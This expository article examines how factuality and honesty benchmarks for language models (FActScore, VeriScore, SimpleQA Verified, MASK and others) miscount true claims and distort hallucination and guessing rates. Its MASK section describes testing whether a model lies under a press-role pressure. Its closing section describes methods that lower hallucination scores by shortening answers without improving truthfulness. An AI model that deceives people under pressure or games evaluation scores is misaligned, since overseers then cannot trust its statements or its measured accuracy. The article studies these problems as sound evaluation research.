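The Llama-3-8B judge had a more extreme version of this problem. It passed Valjakka and colleagues' check of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a false detail, but with the factual prompt it accepted almost all the real answers, including 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated ones. It put Mistral's hallucination rate at 12.7%, its own at 20.7% and Gemma's at 22.3%, the reverse of the order in the human labels.

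## When is a true claim counted as fabricated because the source does not contain it?

A biography has no short reference answer, so evaluators check it claim by claim against Wikipedia or web search results. A true claim fails this test if the source leaves it out or if the search misses the right passage. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked the same biographies against both sources and found that Wikipedia supported about two fifths of the claims that web pages supported.

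### From a text to a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, introduced the procedure that most later methods follow:

1. A language model breaks the text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each.
2. A search retrieves passages from the knowledge source.
3. A person or a language model decides whether the source supports each fact.
4. The score is the share of facts with support.

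Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and paid annotators to check the facts against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%. By definition, the score measures whether a chosen source supports the facts, not whether they are true.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) splits a text using nearly the same instructions. It then replaces vague references such as "she", drops facts it classes as irrelevant and checks the rest with Google. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses Google, but it extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. VERISCORE uses the claim as the search query, and a language model compares it with up to ten results.

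An invented biography might read: "Ines Duarte is a Portuguese marine biologist. She went to school in Faro. She has led the Coastal Institute since 2015. Her work is a lighthouse for young scientists." In this example, a local newspaper's website mentions the school but Wikipedia doesn't. Duarte left the institute last year, and several web pages report this, but her Wikipedia article is out of date.

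| Claim | True? | FActScore (Wikipedia) | SAFE (Google) | VeriScore (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is Portuguese; she is a marine biologist | Yes | Both supported | Both supported | Supported, as one claim |
| She went to school in Faro | Yes | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
| She began leading the institute in 2015 | Yes | Supported | Supported | Part of the next claim |
| She leads the institute | No | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
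| Her work is a lighthouse | Neither | Not supported | Not supported | Left out |
| Score | | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |

All three methods give 67%. FActScore's result includes a false alarm about the school and a missed fabrication about the institute, and both FActScore and SAFE penalize a metaphor. SAFE's relevance check might remove the metaphor, but Song and colleagues found that the check also removes claims that can be checked. Their three raters compared the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from the same texts and preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

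FActScore's annotators could also mark a fact as irrelevant, for instance because it depended on an unsupported one. In one case, they found no support for a singer's appearance in a certain television show, so they marked the statement that it is a television show as irrelevant. Irrelevant facts still count against the score. Excluding them would have raised PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

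### Contradicted or just not found

FActScore labels a claim "not supported" both when Wikipedia contradicts it and when Wikipedia doesn't mention it. A three-way label separates these cases. In Song and colleagues' version, a claim is supported if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none. It is contradicted if some evidence conflicts with at least one part and no other evidence backs that part. All other claims are inconclusive, usually because the search found nothing either way.

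Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims from model answers, of which 176 (55%) were supported, 9 (2.8%) contradicted and 135 (42%) inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, they merged them with the inconclusive claims, and VeriScore reports a single unsupported share, which is 45% in this sample. Even if every supported claim is true, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 2.8% to 45%, and readers can't see this range from the merged figure alone.

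The same problem appears with a newer model. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Where the subject had a Wikipedia page, an AI judge checked claims from the article against that page. It found that 68.4% were supported, 1.2% were contradicted and 30.5% were neither. Counting both contradicted and undecided claims as hallucinations would give a rate of nearly a third. Leaving out the undecided claims, as one of the paper's measures does, gives a rate below 2%. The true rate depends almost entirely on how many of the undecided claims are true, which neither calculation measures.

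A low share of contradicted claims is weak evidence of accuracy because encyclopedias seldom record what did not happen. If a model invents a school for Duarte, her article contradicts the claim only if it names another school and the grader assumes she attended just one.

The share of unsupported claims found to be contradicted also depends on the kind of error and on how thoroughly someone looks. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI and found that sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. In Song and colleagues' sample, only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims were contradicted. PerplexityAI often copied from web pages, and some of its errors were small and easy to refute, such as "Pitcher of the Year" for "Pitcher of the Week". Song and colleagues' annotators also had only the search results to check against.

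A "not found" label depends partly on how well the annotator searched, so one successful search should outweigh several failed ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) follows this rule. If one annotator finds evidence for or against a claim and another finds too little to decide, the first annotator's label stands.

Current papers differ in how they treat claims that cannot be verified. *ElementCheck* (2026) instructs its AI judge to answer "not enough evidence" when it cannot verify part of a claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, labels claims only as supported or unsupported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker, and treats a high share of supported claims as minimal hallucination.

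### How much does Wikipedia leave out?

Min and colleagues knew that gaps in Wikipedia could cause true statements to be counted as unsupported, so they searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which they found on Google Books. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage is high, but with a sample of 30, the true share of unsupported facts that have support elsewhere could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

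Wikipedia's coverage looks much worse in Amatya and colleagues' results. They collected biographies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from versions of it trained with five methods meant to improve factuality. They used the same AI judge to check each claim, first against ten web search results and then against the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. About three fifths of the claims that the web results supported had no support in the article.

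The 10% and the three fifths are shares of different things. Min and colleagues started with claims that Wikipedia didn't support, most of which were probably false, and asked how many were true. Amatya and colleagues started with claims that had web support and asked how many Wikipedia lacked. Their measure is much closer to the false-alarm rate $a$, the share of true statements that an evaluation flags.

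The first figure can be converted into the second. Let $s$ be the share of claims that the source supports and $u$ the share of the remaining claims that are true. If every supported claim is true, then

$$a = \frac{(1-s)\,u}{s + (1-s)\,u}$$

For the least-known people, Wikipedia supported only 16% of ChatGPT's facts. If 10% of the unsupported facts are true ($u$ = 10%), then 100 such facts include 16 true ones with support and 8.4 true ones without. Wikipedia therefore lacks 8.4 of the 24.4 true facts, or 34%. The estimate is rough because the 30 facts also covered slightly better-known people, but it shows that even a low $u$ can mean flagging one true claim in three.

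The untrained Llama model made about 28 claims per biography, of which 12.0 had web support and 5.5 had Wikipedia support. Nearly all of the 5.5 also had web support, so about 7 of the 22 claims that Wikipedia didn't support, or roughly a third, had support elsewhere. This is still well above the 10% reported by Min and colleagues.

Differences in method probably explain some of this gap. Min and colleagues' annotators could look anywhere in English Wikipedia, whereas Amatya and colleagues' program searched only the subject's own article, by matching words in 25-word passages. The program's judge also made mistakes. Two human annotators read the retrieved passages, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 78% of the judge's "unsupported" verdicts. Wikipedia itself therefore omits fewer than three fifths of the web-supported claims.

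The change of source still had a large effect on the scores, and it changed how the models ranked. The average share of supported claims per biography fell from 35% to 14% for the untrained model. Two of the trained versions scored slightly below it with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, one of them by a statistically significant margin.

Checking claims against web search results also produces false alarms. In the same audit, the annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, again counting only cases where they agreed with each other. The search results given to the judge supported about a third of these rejected claims. The annotators judged only whether the evidence supported a claim, so the audit doesn't measure how many true claims the search found no evidence for. The sample also contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so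 these percentages don't give an overall error rate.

### When absence is evidence

Min and colleagues counted several of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts as errors because Wikipedia didn't mention them and should have if they were true. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), which neither her page nor the film's page mentions. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charities, which his page doesn't mention. The first omission is better evidence of an error, because pages about films usually list the cast, while an actor's page could easily leave out donations. But filmographies are not exhaustive either, as *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, warns its annotators.

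How much an omission proves depends on how complete the source is. Suppose that a share $t$ of a model's claims is true, and that the source contains a share $c$ of the true claims and none of the false ones. The probability that a missing claim is true is then

$$\frac{t(1-c)}{t(1-c) + (1-t)}$$

If half the claims are true and the source contains 90% of the true ones, a claim missing from the source has a 9% chance of being true. If the source contains only 20% of the true claims, the chance is 44%.

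Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2021), in *Predicting Document Coverage for Relation Extraction*, tested this idea on web pages about people and organizations. They defined a page's coverage as the share of the known facts of one kind that it contains, so a page that names two of Tesla's five founders has a coverage of 40%. They then sampled 69 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair concerned the same subject and kind of fact, and each appeared on only one website, but one was missing from pages with relatively high coverage and the other from pages with lower coverage.

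The researchers looked the claims up online and found that 40 of the 69 missing from low-coverage pages were correct (58%), compared with 25 of the 69 missing from high-coverage pages (36%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But even on the high-coverage pages, an evaluation that treated absence as proof of fabrication would have wrongly rejected those 25 correct claims.

The exact percentages may not apply to language models, because the claims came from programs that extract facts from web pages, and those programs make their own kinds of mistakes. One program misidentified Susan Wojcicki, then head of Alphabet's subsidiary YouTube, as the head of Alphabet.

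An evaluator needs to know how complete a source is for each kind of fact, which is hard to judge from the page alone. Singhania and colleagues' best program reached an F1 of 39% at recognizing high-coverage pages, and people reached 70%.

### Who loses most

True claims are most likely to be counted as fabricated when few people have written about the subject. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. Much of that fall must be real, because a model sees less text about obscure people during training. But Wikipedia contains less about them too, which would lower the score even if the model were equally accurate about everyone. PerplexityAI's share of supported facts fell by half even though it could search the web.

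Min and colleagues chose only people with a Wikipedia page, so their results leave out the most extreme cases, subjects with no page at all. In *LLMpedia*, 43% of the subjects had no page. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims about these subjects against 133 selected websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. Where those sites had usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims, compared with 68.4% for subjects with a Wikipedia page. This comparison doesn't separate the model's accuracy from the websites' coverage.

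Saeed and Razniewski also point out that Wikipedia favors Western subjects and men and has less about the Global South. A model could be equally accurate about a mayor in Ohio and a mayor in Malawi and still score worse on the second. An evaluator who trusted the scores would conclude that the model hallucinates more about Africa, when the difference might come from Wikipedia's coverage.

When the source is a saved copy, correct claims about later events are counted as fabricated. For example, the 2023 copy of Wikipedia that Amatya and colleagues used can't support a correct statement about an appointment in 2025, so a model with newer training data would lose points for making that statement.

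Specialist knowledge can be missing from a general source as well. Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2022), in *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, ran the same fact-checking program on different sources. In one example, the program labelled the true claim that water vapour is the main greenhouse gas "not enough info" when it used Wikipedia, and "supported" when it used a collection of scientific abstracts. The Wikipedia collection contained only the introductory summaries of articles, so the full articles might have given better results.

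Combining all the sources worked about as well as using the single most suitable one, and sometimes worse. The program passed only the five highest-ranked sentences to its final step, so passages from an unsuitable source could crowd out better ones.

All of this works against models that know more than the source, like the detailed model in the earlier example.

### False claims that find support

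Knowledge sources also contain errors, and a grader can accept a false claim because it matches one of them. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but Min and colleagues point out that he commercialized the metal detector and did not invent it. A grader that relied on the title could accept the claim that he invented it. Wikipedia also gave both 2008 and 2009 as the start of Tim Fischer's term as Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. A grader that finds only one of the passages would accept whichever year it contains.

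Nobody knows how many true claims are counted as fabricated because the source does not contain them, but Wikipedia's citations give some indication of how much of its content readers can verify. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,485 articles about people and found that 19.3% of the claims in the introductions had no support in the rest of the article. Among main-text claims from sentences with publicly accessible citations, 26.5% had no support in the cited pages.

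These rates count unsupported claims, which are not necessarily false. Many of the unsupported claims in the introductions were dates and places of birth or death, which may well be correct, and some claims in the main text may rest on books or paywalled articles. An AI model did most of the labelling, although it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Even so, a model's claim can count as supported because it matches a Wikipedia sentence that nobody can easily verify.

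A grader can also miss a fabrication when the evidence is a poor match for the claim. One of FActScore's automatic graders accepted the statement that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. Min and colleagues attribute this to the grader associating his name with that nationality. A person can be both, so the statement may be true, but the grader had no evidence for it. A search can also return pages about a different person with the same name.

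Errors of this kind can be offset in the overall score by errors in the opposite direction. Min and colleagues compared two automatic graders on ChatGPT's biographies, which human annotators had scored at 58.3%. A grader based on ChatGPT was better at identifying unsupported facts (an F1 of 80, against 70 for the other), but it scored the biographies at 65.1% because most of its mistakes were accepting facts it should have rejected. The other grader, based on a small Llama model, made more mistakes on individual facts, but they nearly cancelled out, and its score was 58.7%. FActScore's advertised error rate of less than 2% applies to overall scores like these, not to individual verdicts.

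When a true claim is counted as fabricated, the cause is often poor retrieval. In 70% of 30 wrong verdicts from the ChatGPT-based grader, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. Walden and colleagues found that standard search methods did much worse when the evidence for a claim was spread over two or three sentences than when it was in one. A true claim that depends on several sentences is therefore more likely to be marked unsupported, even if the source contains all the evidence for it.

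### Bad labels in the tests for fact-checkers

Researchers choose automatic fact-checkers by testing them on benchmarks of statements that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 of these benchmarks and found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%).

Seo and colleagues had four large language models judge every example and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the label. AI judges then removed cases where the model's reasoning was poor, and two people reviewed each of the remaining 344. This search may have missed other errors, so the counts are minimums for this collection. The combined share of 16% doesn't apply to the original benchmarks, because the researchers had already removed statements that seemed unverifiable and had balanced the two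 labels.

In one ambiguous example, a statement refers to Manchester United by its nickname, "Red Devils", while the document uses "United". An annotator who knows the nickname would probably label the statement supported, but one who doesn't might label it unsupported. About a fifth of the ambiguous cases depended on outside knowledge like this. More often, the document gave incomplete information or the wording allowed more than one reading.

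Most of the corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. After the cleanup, the collection had about a fifth fewer unsupported statements. It had slightly more supported ones, even though the researchers had removed all the ambiguous statements. Human annotators had evidently overlooked support that was in the document. A fact-checker trained or selected on the original labels could make the same mistake and flag supported statements as unsupported.

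The corrections also changed how the fact-checkers ranked. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, had ranked second of nine on the original labels, ahead of OpenAI's much larger o1. On the corrected labels it fell to fifth, while o1 rose from third to second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had helped find the errors.

The search could still favor models that resemble those four, because it only examined labels that at least one of them disagreed with. This probably also explains why o1 reached an F1 of only 9.4% on the ambiguous examples, far below random guessing. Seo and colleagues selected these examples because a large model's well-reasoned answer conflicted with the label, so a similar model would probably disagree with most of the labels too. Their own suggested explanation is that the benchmarks label unclear cases differently.

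## What do wrong or missing answers do to honesty and abstention scores?

A few wrong reference answers can double the measured hallucination rate of a model that knows almost everything. This happens when the rate is calculated only over the questions the model didn't get right. A very good model has few such questions, so each correct answer that the grader rejects raises the rate substantially.

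### Three grades and two rates

Such rates need three grades instead of two. In SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in late 2024, an AI judge marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" is not attempted. If a model gets $C$ questions right and $W$ wrong and declines $A$, evaluators usually report one of these rates:

$$\text{error rate among attempts} = \frac{W}{C+W} \qquad\qquad \text{guessing rate} = \frac{W}{W+A}$$

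The guessing rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, on the questions it doesn't get right. Some benchmarks call it the hallucination rate.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on a corrected version of the benchmark. The table gives results for three of them, with both rates calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Error rate among attempts | Guessing rate |
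|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 44% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 46% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 46% | 20% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were equally reliable when they answered, but GPT-5 answered almost everything, so its guessing rate was more than four times as high. It also gave more than twice as many right answers, which neither rate shows.

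SimpleQA's main score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that were correct. It simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{C}{C + W + A/2}$$

so declining costs half as much as a wrong answer. A guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-5 had an F1 of 52.3%, so even a guess with a 30% chance of being right would have paid off.

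It is not always clear whether a model has declined to answer or answered wrongly. Haas and colleagues had the judge grade the same responses ten times and read the ones whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was 7, and the model replied that the show doesn't give an exact number. The reply can be read as declining to answer, but it also makes a claim about the show, which is false if the reference is right. Haas and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions so that it would consistently grade evasive replies as not attempted, which means the claim isn't counted as an error even if it is false.

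### Thirty wrong references in a thousand

OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had real problems, such as ambiguity or conflicting sources. Suppose that 3% of the references in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, spread at random, and that a hypothetical expert model actually gets 970 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 20. The grader compares about 29 of its right answers with wrong references and marks them incorrect. The table compares this model with a weaker hypothetical one, leaving out the rare case where a false answer matches a wrong reference.

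| Per 1,000 questions | Expert model, true → recorded | Weaker model, true → recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 970 → 941 | 600 → 582 |
| Incorrect | 10 → 39 | 160 → 178 |
| Not attempted | 20 → 20 | 240 → 240 |
| Error rate among attempts | 1.0% → 4.0% | 21.1% → 23.4% |
| Guessing rate | 33% → 66% | 40% → 43% |

The expert model's guessing rate doubles and the weaker model's barely moves, which reverses their order. If $e$ is the share of wrong references, the recorded guessing rate is

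$$\frac{W + eC}{W + eC + A}$$

As a model knows more, $eC$ grows while $W$ and $A$ shrink, so $eC$ makes up a larger share of their total. Wrong references distort the error rate among attempts less. They can add at most 3 points to it here, though that is enough to quadruple the expert model's rate.

Even with perfect references, the guessing rate can get worse when a model improves. If the expert model learned the answers to 15 of the 20 questions it used to decline, its true guessing rate would rise from 33% to 67%, even though it made no more false statements than before.

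Declining protects a model from bad references, because the grader can recognize "I don't know" without checking the reference. Suppose a cautious version of the expert model answers only half as many questions and gets 485 right and 5 wrong. Bad references then cause about 15 false alarms instead of 29, and the model's guessing rate rises from 1.0% to only 3.7%. Its error rate among attempts still rises from 1.0% to 4.0%, as the expert's does. To keep that rate down too, the model would have to decline the questions whose references are flawed. This is plausible when the flaw comes from a disagreement between sources, which may also make a careful model unsure, but less so when the reference's writer simply made a mistake.

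### Justified confidence that looks like overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. In practice, researchers compare confidence with grades. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, define calibration as agreement between a model's confidence and the average score from a verifier, which for multiple-choice questions checks whether the answer equals the stored label. They sort $n$ answers by confidence into groups $B_i$ and calculate the expected calibration error:

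$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{c}_i - \bar{v}_i\bigr|$$

Here $\bar{c}_i$ is the average confidence in a group and $\bar{v}_i$ is the average score.

The expert model in the example is right on 99% of its attempts. If it gives each answer with 99% confidence, it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its recorded accuracy is 96%, so it appears overconfident by 3 points. Lowering its confidence to match the grades would close this gap but make the model underconfident.

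When a model is highly confident in an answer that differs from the label, Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that the label is wrong, especially if a second model also disagrees with the label. A calibration score can't distinguish a wrong label from a wrong answer because it is calculated as if every label were correct.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas and colleagues at Google reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. Most of the questions they removed had correct answers. The original set was repetitive in places, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also removed 809 questions that cited websites whose publishers restrict AI companies' use of their pages.

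| After this step | Questions left | F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Removing shared sources and near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Removing sources with restrictions on AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balancing topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolving conflicts over names, dates and places | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Removing numbers on which sources conflict | 1,073 | 56.5% |
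| Accepting a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Dropping questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The three steps that dealt with faulty references raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points, and the last step lowered it by 2.8. Haas and colleagues included the last step because the corrections had made the benchmark easier and they wanted to leave room for future models to improve. The final score was only half a point above the original, so comparing just those two scores would understate how much the bad references mattered.

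The corrections removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, far more than OpenAI's 3%, but the two figures measure different things. Haas and colleagues had already favored difficult questions in the earlier steps. For instance, when several questions shared a source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Selecting for difficulty concentrates wrong reference answers, as Guo found for image benchmarks. The 12% also includes questions whose sources merely disagreed, but it excludes questions the researchers kept after correcting the reference answer.

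The ranges for numbers offer the cleanest comparison because the questions stayed the same. One model answered that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference was 8,282. The original judge marked this incorrect, while the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still have to match exactly. The ranges prevent some unreasonable rejections, but they also lead the judge to accept some answers with false details. One question asked for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the new judge accepts a figure that is off by 46, although the model called it exact and attributed it to official statistics.

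The corrected benchmark swapped only two neighboring pairs in the ranking of 13 models. Four models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount. o4-mini gained 2.9 points, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 3.5 to 4.4. GPT-4o was one of three models used to help select the difficult questions, and the two Claude models are closely related to another of the three. Their losses may therefore come from the selection rather than the corrections, though the Gemini models showed no comparable loss.

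Models with search tools scored almost perfectly on the final set, so few of the remaining reference answers can conflict with what a search finds. This is reassuring, but it isn't an independent audit, because the searches may lead to the same web pages the answers came from.

### AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond

Recent models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses this rate as the hallucination rate in its benchmark AA-Omniscience. In October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or erroneous. The benchmark's combined score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, fell by 2 points for the average model. Because the company made all these changes at once, we can't tell from the drop how much the faulty questions had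 affected the score.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the earlier Gemini 4 Argon had the two lowest hallucination rates of any model, at 11% and 4%. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had hallucination rates of 50%. Claude's combined score of 48 implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly, more than either Gemini model, but Gemini 4 Carbon still came first with 54 because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

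GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly. The rate could have risen from GPT-6 Astra's 50% without the new model making more false statements, because it would also rise if the model had learned the answers to questions that its predecessor declined.

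Wrong references could inflate these rates by a few percentage points. If 3% of the references were wrong, as OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA, and each model knew the true answer to those questions as often as to the others, the true rate would be about 1% instead of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7% instead of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 47% instead of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. The order would stay the same, but around 70% of the errors recorded for Argon would be correct answers marked wrong. Small differences between very cautious models therefore mean little unless someone has checked the references.

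Outsiders cannot easily check the reference answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a set of 3,000 questions that is kept private, which helps keep the answers out of training data but also hides them from reviewers. The company has released a public subset, on which models score about the same as on the full set. Anyone can check the subset's reference answers, but the result would apply to the private questions only if their reference answers were equally good.

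Experts' questions can be even harder to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a test of 2,500 specialist questions on which the models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration. Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the test, explains that its makers removed questions whose answers were easy to find by web search. This made the exam harder for models with search tools, but it also prevents reviewers from confirming a reference answer with a quick search. The research organization FutureHouse later reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

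Even if a quarter of the references were wrong, that couldn't explain the early models' poor calibration. A model that was truly right 90% of the time would still score about 68%, far above what any model achieved then. Current models score high enough for wrong references to matter much more.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the original exam, have refined it into HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis gives this composition in announcing its results but doesn't list the answers that the makers corrected. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 got only 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. The knowledge questions may be harder for models, or more of their reference answers may still be wrong. HLE-Diamond reports a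 single accuracy figure, so a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that makes something up.

### Honesty as saying what one believes

In one sense of honesty, even a true statement is dishonest if the speaker believes it is false. None of these scores measures honesty in that sense. The MASK benchmark (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to mislead.

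Suppose a company has recalled a heater because it can catch fire. A test in the style of MASK would go like this:

1. The model receives instructions to act as the company's press assistant and protect its reputation. A journalist then asks whether there has been a recall. The model's reply is its statement.
2. In separate conversations without the press role, the model answers neutral questions about the same fact. If its answers agree with each other, they count as its belief.
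3. An AI judge works out what each reply implies about the recall. If the statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied. An evasive reply, such as a referral to the company's website, is not a lie.

MASK uses the true answer only for a separate accuracy score, which compares the model's belief with the facts. A wrong reference answer can therefore make a model look ignorant but not dishonest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, a difference that a score combining the two would have hidden.

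When a model's neutral answers contradict each other, MASK records no belief for that item, so the model's statement can't count as a lie. A model can therefore appear more honest only because it has fewer stable beliefs. Suppose two models each contradict 30% of their stable beliefs under pressure. If one has stable beliefs on 95% of the items and the other on 60%, they lie on 28.5% and 18% of all items. Reporting lies as a share of the items with a stable belief avoids this problem, but the two models are then compared on different items.

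A few replies are also an incomplete record of what a model believes. If the instructions in the first step contain information that the model lacks in the second, it may sincerely give different answers and still be counted as lying. So may a model that treats the press role as fiction, as an actor would. The opposite error is also possible. If a model internally represents the truth but gives the same false answer everywhere, perhaps because its developer trained it to, MASK would classify its statement as honest.

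### Labels for what a model knows

A third approach is to estimate which questions a model knows the answers to, then check whether it answers those and declines the others. Researchers ask the model each question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and compare its answers with a reference. They label the fact "known" if enough answers match and "unknown" otherwise.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts into four levels of knowledge instead of two. A fact is highly known if the model's most likely answer is always correct, whichever example questions the prompt includes, and maybe known if that answer is only sometimes correct. It is weakly known if the most likely answer is never correct but some randomly sampled answers are, and unknown if the model never answers correctly.

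Repeating the question helps if the grader misses correct answers at random. Suppose a model always gives the right answer but words it differently each time, and the grader recognizes 80% of the wordings. If the question is asked ten times and one match is enough to label a fact "known", practically every such fact gets the label. If all ten answers have to match, only 11% of the facts get it, and the labels greatly understate the model's knowledge. However, requiring only one match is too lenient for yes/no questions, because a model that guesses at random will almost certainly be right at least once in ten tries.

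Repeating a question cannot make up for a wrong or missing reference answer. On the earlier question about Beijing's former name, where the reference was "Peking", a model that correctly answers "Jicheng" ten times out of ten is marked wrong ten times. Its consistency suggests that it knows the name, but the evaluation labels it as not knowing. The evaluation then counts the correct answer as a failure to admit ignorance and "I don't know" as honest. A model trained on such labels could learn to decline questions it can answer.

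Wrong reference answers again inflate the apparent rate of guessing. Suppose a model knows 600 of 1,000 facts and answers all of those questions, and it guesses on 40 of the 400 it doesn't know, or 10%. If 3% of the references are wrong, 18 known facts are counted as unknown, and the recorded rate rises to 58 out of 418, or 14%.

### Which kind of honesty to measure

The best argument for scores based on accuracy and abstention is that false statements do harm whether or not the model believes them. Someone who asks about a drug dosage, for example, needs the right number or a clear "I don't know". These scores also depend only on what the model says, so nobody has to decide whether it has beliefs. But they require a reliable record of the facts, and they can't distinguish ignorance from deception. A model can also get a perfect guessing rate by declining every question, so the share of correct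 answers should be reported with it.

Scoring with known/unknown labels doesn't penalize a model for what it never learned, but does penalize it for declining a question it could have answered. However, the labels can be wrong if the reference is faulty or if a few samples misrepresent what the model knows.

Of these approaches, only comparing statements with beliefs addresses deception directly. It matters most when a model has a reason to mislead, as in sales or in reports on its own work, and it still works where no complete record of the facts exists. Critics can object that calling agreement among a few replies a "belief" overstates it. A model with consistently false beliefs can also get a perfect score, so a high MASK score alone is little help in choosing a medical assistant. SimpleQA, in turn, is little help in investigating whether a model conceals its mistakes.

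## Can a method seem to reduce hallucinations without doing so?

A method can seem to reduce hallucinations more than it does. In an experiment by Wang and Lai, one method removed all 159 invented objects that the benchmark's word list could recognize, but invented objects outside the list rose from 153 to 210. Judged by the benchmark alone, the method would have seemed to eliminate the problem, although the total fell by only about a third.

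A method can improve a model's score without making the model more truthful. It can make the model avoid recognizable words, say less, or give answers that look more like the references. A researcher who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best score can end up with such a method by accident.

### Saying less

CHAIR's per-caption rate rises with the number of objects a caption names, so a method can lower it just by shortening captions. If each object has an independent 10% chance of being invented, naming six objects instead of ten lowers the rate from 65% to 47%.

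This effect also changes the per-object rate when the omitted objects are less reliable than the others, as they often are, because hallucinations cluster towards the end of long captions. Suppose a caption names eight objects, and the model is right about the first five 95% of the time and about the last three 75% of the time. The per-object rate is 12.5%. If the caption stops after five objects, the rate falls to 5%, but the reader loses about a third of the real objects, and the model is no better at recognizing what is in the photo. Annotators also skip many of the small things that models mention late, so stopping early removes some correct mentions that would have been counted as hallucinations.

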